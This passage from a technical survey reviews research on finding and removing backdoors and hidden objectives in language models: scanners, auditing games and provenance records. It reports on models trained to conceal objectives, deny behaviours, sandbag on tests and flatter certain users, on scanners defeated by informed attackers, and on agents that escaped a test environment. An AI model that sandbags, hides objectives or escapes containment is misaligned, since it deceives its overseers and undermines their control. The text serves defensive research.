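Whether inspection can find a backdoor also depends on how it was installed. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers an attacker whose secret rule for recognising triggers enters the training only through the labels of planted examples. If training on those examples teaches the model the rule, a defender with the full weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used could run the same training procedure and recover the rule. The attacker therefore could not use this method to install a rule that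 was too hard for the defender to learn. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with this argument.

Kaneko's result slightly favors developers who train on data themselves, because a stranger who can only plant documents has less power to hide a rule than a supplier who can write directly to the weights. But the result does not help discover a backdoor, because the defender must already have examples of inputs that do and do not trigger it, perhaps from an investigation after something has gone wrong.

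### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Defenders can sometimes remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing one's hands, which removes invisible germs and does no harm if there are none.

Their simplest example is a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo 100 (keeping only the last two digits) but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To find 20 + 30, a user picks a random number, say 57, and asks the program for 20 + 57, which is 77, and for 30 − 57, which is 73. The user then asks for 77 + 73, which gives 50. All three questions are random, so the chance that the program answers all of them correctly is about 0.85³, or 61%. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. This works even if someone has deliberately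 corrupted the answer to 20 + 30, because the user almost never asks the program that question.

The researchers proved that similar methods work for models when the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain simple yes-or-no rules, such as shallow decision trees. The methods work without trusting the supplier or examining the weights, and the cleaned model gives essentially the same answers whether or not the original had a backdoor. But they rely on splitting a question into random ones whose answers can be combined to answer the original, and nobody knows how to do that for a request to write a program or summarise a contract.

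An older approach is to add random noise to several copies of an input and average the answers, so that a slight alteration no longer flips the result. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that this works only if the noise is large compared with the alteration, and a supplier who knows how much noise to expect can plan for it.

For language models, the evidence on removing backdoors is experimental. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites work in which a specialised form of training, applied to a model's internal activations, made backdoors easier to remove without knowledge of the trigger. These results are more encouraging than those for ordinary fine-tuning, but they don't guarantee that the method would work on a different kind of backdoor.

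### Scanners in practice

Practical scanners look for signs that ordinary backdoors tend to leave. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built one that doesn't need to know the trigger or the hidden behaviour in advance. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the planted examples. The scanner first gets the model to reproduce text from its training and searches 510 outputs for strings that recur. It then puts each candidate string in front of some ordinary questions and looks for three signs:

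- the model processes the string almost separately from the question
- its next words become unusually predictable
- its answers differ from those it gives without the string

Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten best candidates really changes the model's behaviour.

| Models scanned | Reported as backdoored |
|---|---|
| Backdoor with one fixed reply | 36 of 41 (88%) |
| Backdoor that adds security holes to code | 5 of 6 |
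| Clean models | 0 of 13 |

The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion weights, and the researchers trained them in several ways. But all 41 models in the first row had the same trigger and reply, so the 88% shows how well the scanner works across different models, not across different backdoors. Only 13 models were clean, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%.

The last step also requires some measure of behaviour. For insecure code, the researchers used a program that counts security holes and looked for triggers that at least doubled them. A backdoor that gave bad medical advice would need a different measure, which someone would have to devise. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed replies and may miss other types, and recommends using it as one defence among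 several. Memorisation isn't a reliable sign of a backdoor either, since Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of it in their own backdoored model.

Scanners can also fail against a supplier who knows how they work. Khilar developed a method that reads only the weights, without running the model, and names a word fragment from the trigger. It was right for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, but for none of 16 when the attacker knew which weights it would read. In eight of those 16 models, the trigger still ranked first at one of the places the method examined, but the way the method combined its evidence gave the wrong answer. Like the adapter detectors, these scanners provide good evidence about the kinds of backdoor used to test them and much weaker evidence about other kinds.

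Other detectors monitor a model's activations as it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also reports that simple detectors of this kind predicted when deliberately backdoored models would misbehave, ranking such cases above normal ones more than 99% of the time. Like the detector that Chen and colleagues ran on merged models, these detectors react only when the trigger is present.

### Searching for a planted objective

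In an *auditing game*, one group trains a model to have a secret and another group tries to find it. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to exploit known biases in the program that scored its answers, and to conceal this. Three of the four teams found the hidden objective, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) in *AuditBench*. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that the successful teams relied heavily on samples of the training data. The unsuccessful team could only send the model requests and read its replies.

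That team had neither the weights nor the data, so the game doesn't show which of the two matters more. The difference is important to adopters, because someone who downloads an open-weight model often has the weights but not the training data.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game run by the UK AI Security Institute. *Sandbagging* means deliberately underperforming on a test. The investigators received five models, two of which were sandbagging. The other three were honest but had distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives. After 160 hours, the investigators had classified only one of the five correctly, having wrongly accused all three honest models and missed one of the sandbaggers. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they got two right, one fewer than if they had declared every model honest.

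Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at identifying it. Training on a single worked example of the test restored every sandbagging model's full performance. Some honest models also improved, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been holding back. The researchers recommend this kind of training as a short-term precaution but warn that it may work less well on models that sandbag for reasons of their own.

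Games with human teams are slow, and nobody can repeat them once the players know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built a set of 56 models for an AI investigator to examine. Like the teachers in Prasanna and colleagues' experiment, each model has a hidden behaviour that it has learned to deny. The 14 behaviours include flattering the user. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model in every test and had one additional tool in most of them.

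| Additional tool | Access to the model | Behaviour identified |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chat | 35.5% |
| Summaries of Petri's conversations | Chat | 30.9% |
| Many generated openings for the model to continue as plain text | Replies outside the usual chat format | 58.0% |
| Many generated prompts for which the model writes the user's next message | Replies outside the usual chat format | 53.2% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Activations | 22.3% |

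More access did not reliably make the investigator more successful. Steering made the models confess to faults they did not have, which sent the investigator after false leads. Other tools found good evidence that the investigator then ignored or misread. The investigator could also have a model continue plain text, but in two thirds of the runs it never used this option unless another program generated the openings.

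The investigator's success also depended heavily on how a model had learned its behaviour. Averaged across all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest kind of model, which had learned from documents describing the behaviour. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest kind, which had learned from demonstrations and then undergone a stronger form of training against confession. An adopter usually doesn't know which kind a suspect model resembles.

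One case shows that a model can supply good test inputs itself. Some of the models gave researchers from Anthropic only positive feedback but behaved normally with everyone else, and the investigator rarely discovered this by chatting with them. When it had the models write the user's side of a conversation, they invented users who worked at Anthropic. The investigator then knew what to ask, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

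These success rates reflect lenient scoring, because the investigator could make ten guesses about each model and the researchers counted a run as successful if any of them was right. All 56 models also had something to find, so the benchmark doesn't measure false accusations, which were the main problem in the sandbagging game.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to report what they had learned. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one base model to have known behaviours, then trained a single adapter that made each copy describe its own. The adapter can be loaded on other models with the same base. On the 56 models, it raised the investigator's success rate to 59%, compared with 44% for the best tool that used the model's activations. Its advantage over the best text-based tool is unclear, because Shenoy and colleagues give that tool's rate as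 53% while Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0%.

The adapter was less useful for explaining why a model behaved as it did. On a copy of the model from Anthropic's 2025 game, it revealed 16 of 52 behaviours, compared with 2 when the researchers questioned the model without it, but it never revealed the objective that connected them. It was also weaker on behaviour that the base model already had before the adapter was trained. It correctly reported two such behaviours 8% and 10% of the time, compared with 22% and 26% when fine-tuning had added them later. The method is therefore more useful for checking a fine-tuned model than its base model.

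The kind of access an auditor needs depends on the question. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small detectors with different amounts of access, data and computing power. More data and computing power helped more than access to the model's internals in measuring whether a model treats two groups differently. Access to the internals was decisive in detecting whether a developer had substituted false answers during an audit. In detecting lies by a language model, one layer of activations gave most of the benefit, and adding more layers did not always help with unfamiliar kinds of lie.

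Real auditors often have less access than the players in these games. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation into how OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Three researchers had six days and seven agreed questions, and they could not query the main model involved.

### Records of where a component came from

Provenance records can establish some facts that no behavioural test can. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the *Nature* paper on subliminal learning, concludes in its abstract that safety evaluations may need to examine the origins of models and training data, and the processes used to create them, as well as behaviour. For example, an accurate record would show whether a student model shares its teacher's base model, which nobody could tell by reading the teacher's text.

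A digital signature gives a file of weights the same protection as a written skill. It protects against impostors and later tampering, but not against a backdoor already in the weights when the supplier signed them.

A *bill of materials* lists what went into a system, such as its base model, data sets, adapters and software. Adopters can use it to decide what to check and, if someone later finds a flaw in a component, to identify which systems contain that component. But its reliability depends on the supplier's knowledge and honesty. A supplier can list a data set accurately without knowing that a stranger planted documents in it.

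A reproducible training run gives stronger evidence. The supplier publishes the data, the program and the random numbers, and someone else repeats the training to see whether it produces the same weights. As with Wheeler's check on compilers, a match rules out hidden additions but not flaws in what the supplier published. If the data contained the 250 planted documents from Souly and colleagues' experiments, repeating the training would reproduce the backdoor. The check also takes as much computation as the original training, and small differences between computers can prevent an exact match.

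The random numbers used in training also need checking, since the supplier in the white-box theorem changes nothing else. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could provide them, that the supplier could prove it had drawn them fairly, or that several independent servers could generate them together. A supplier could also use cryptographic proofs to show that it had carried out the training correctly, without anyone repeating it, though producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training. These methods suit a client who knows exactly what training to ask for and only needs someone to run it, but they are much less useful if the client depends on the supplier to design the training.

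Official guidance recommends both record-keeping and inspection. In 2024 the US standards institute NIST published Special Publication 800-218A, which advises developers of generative AI to track the provenance of training data where it is known, and to look for signs of poisoning and tampering before using the data. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance on securing AI data, which recommends digital signatures and provenance tracking. Microsoft also advises adopters to scan model files for ordinary malicious software.
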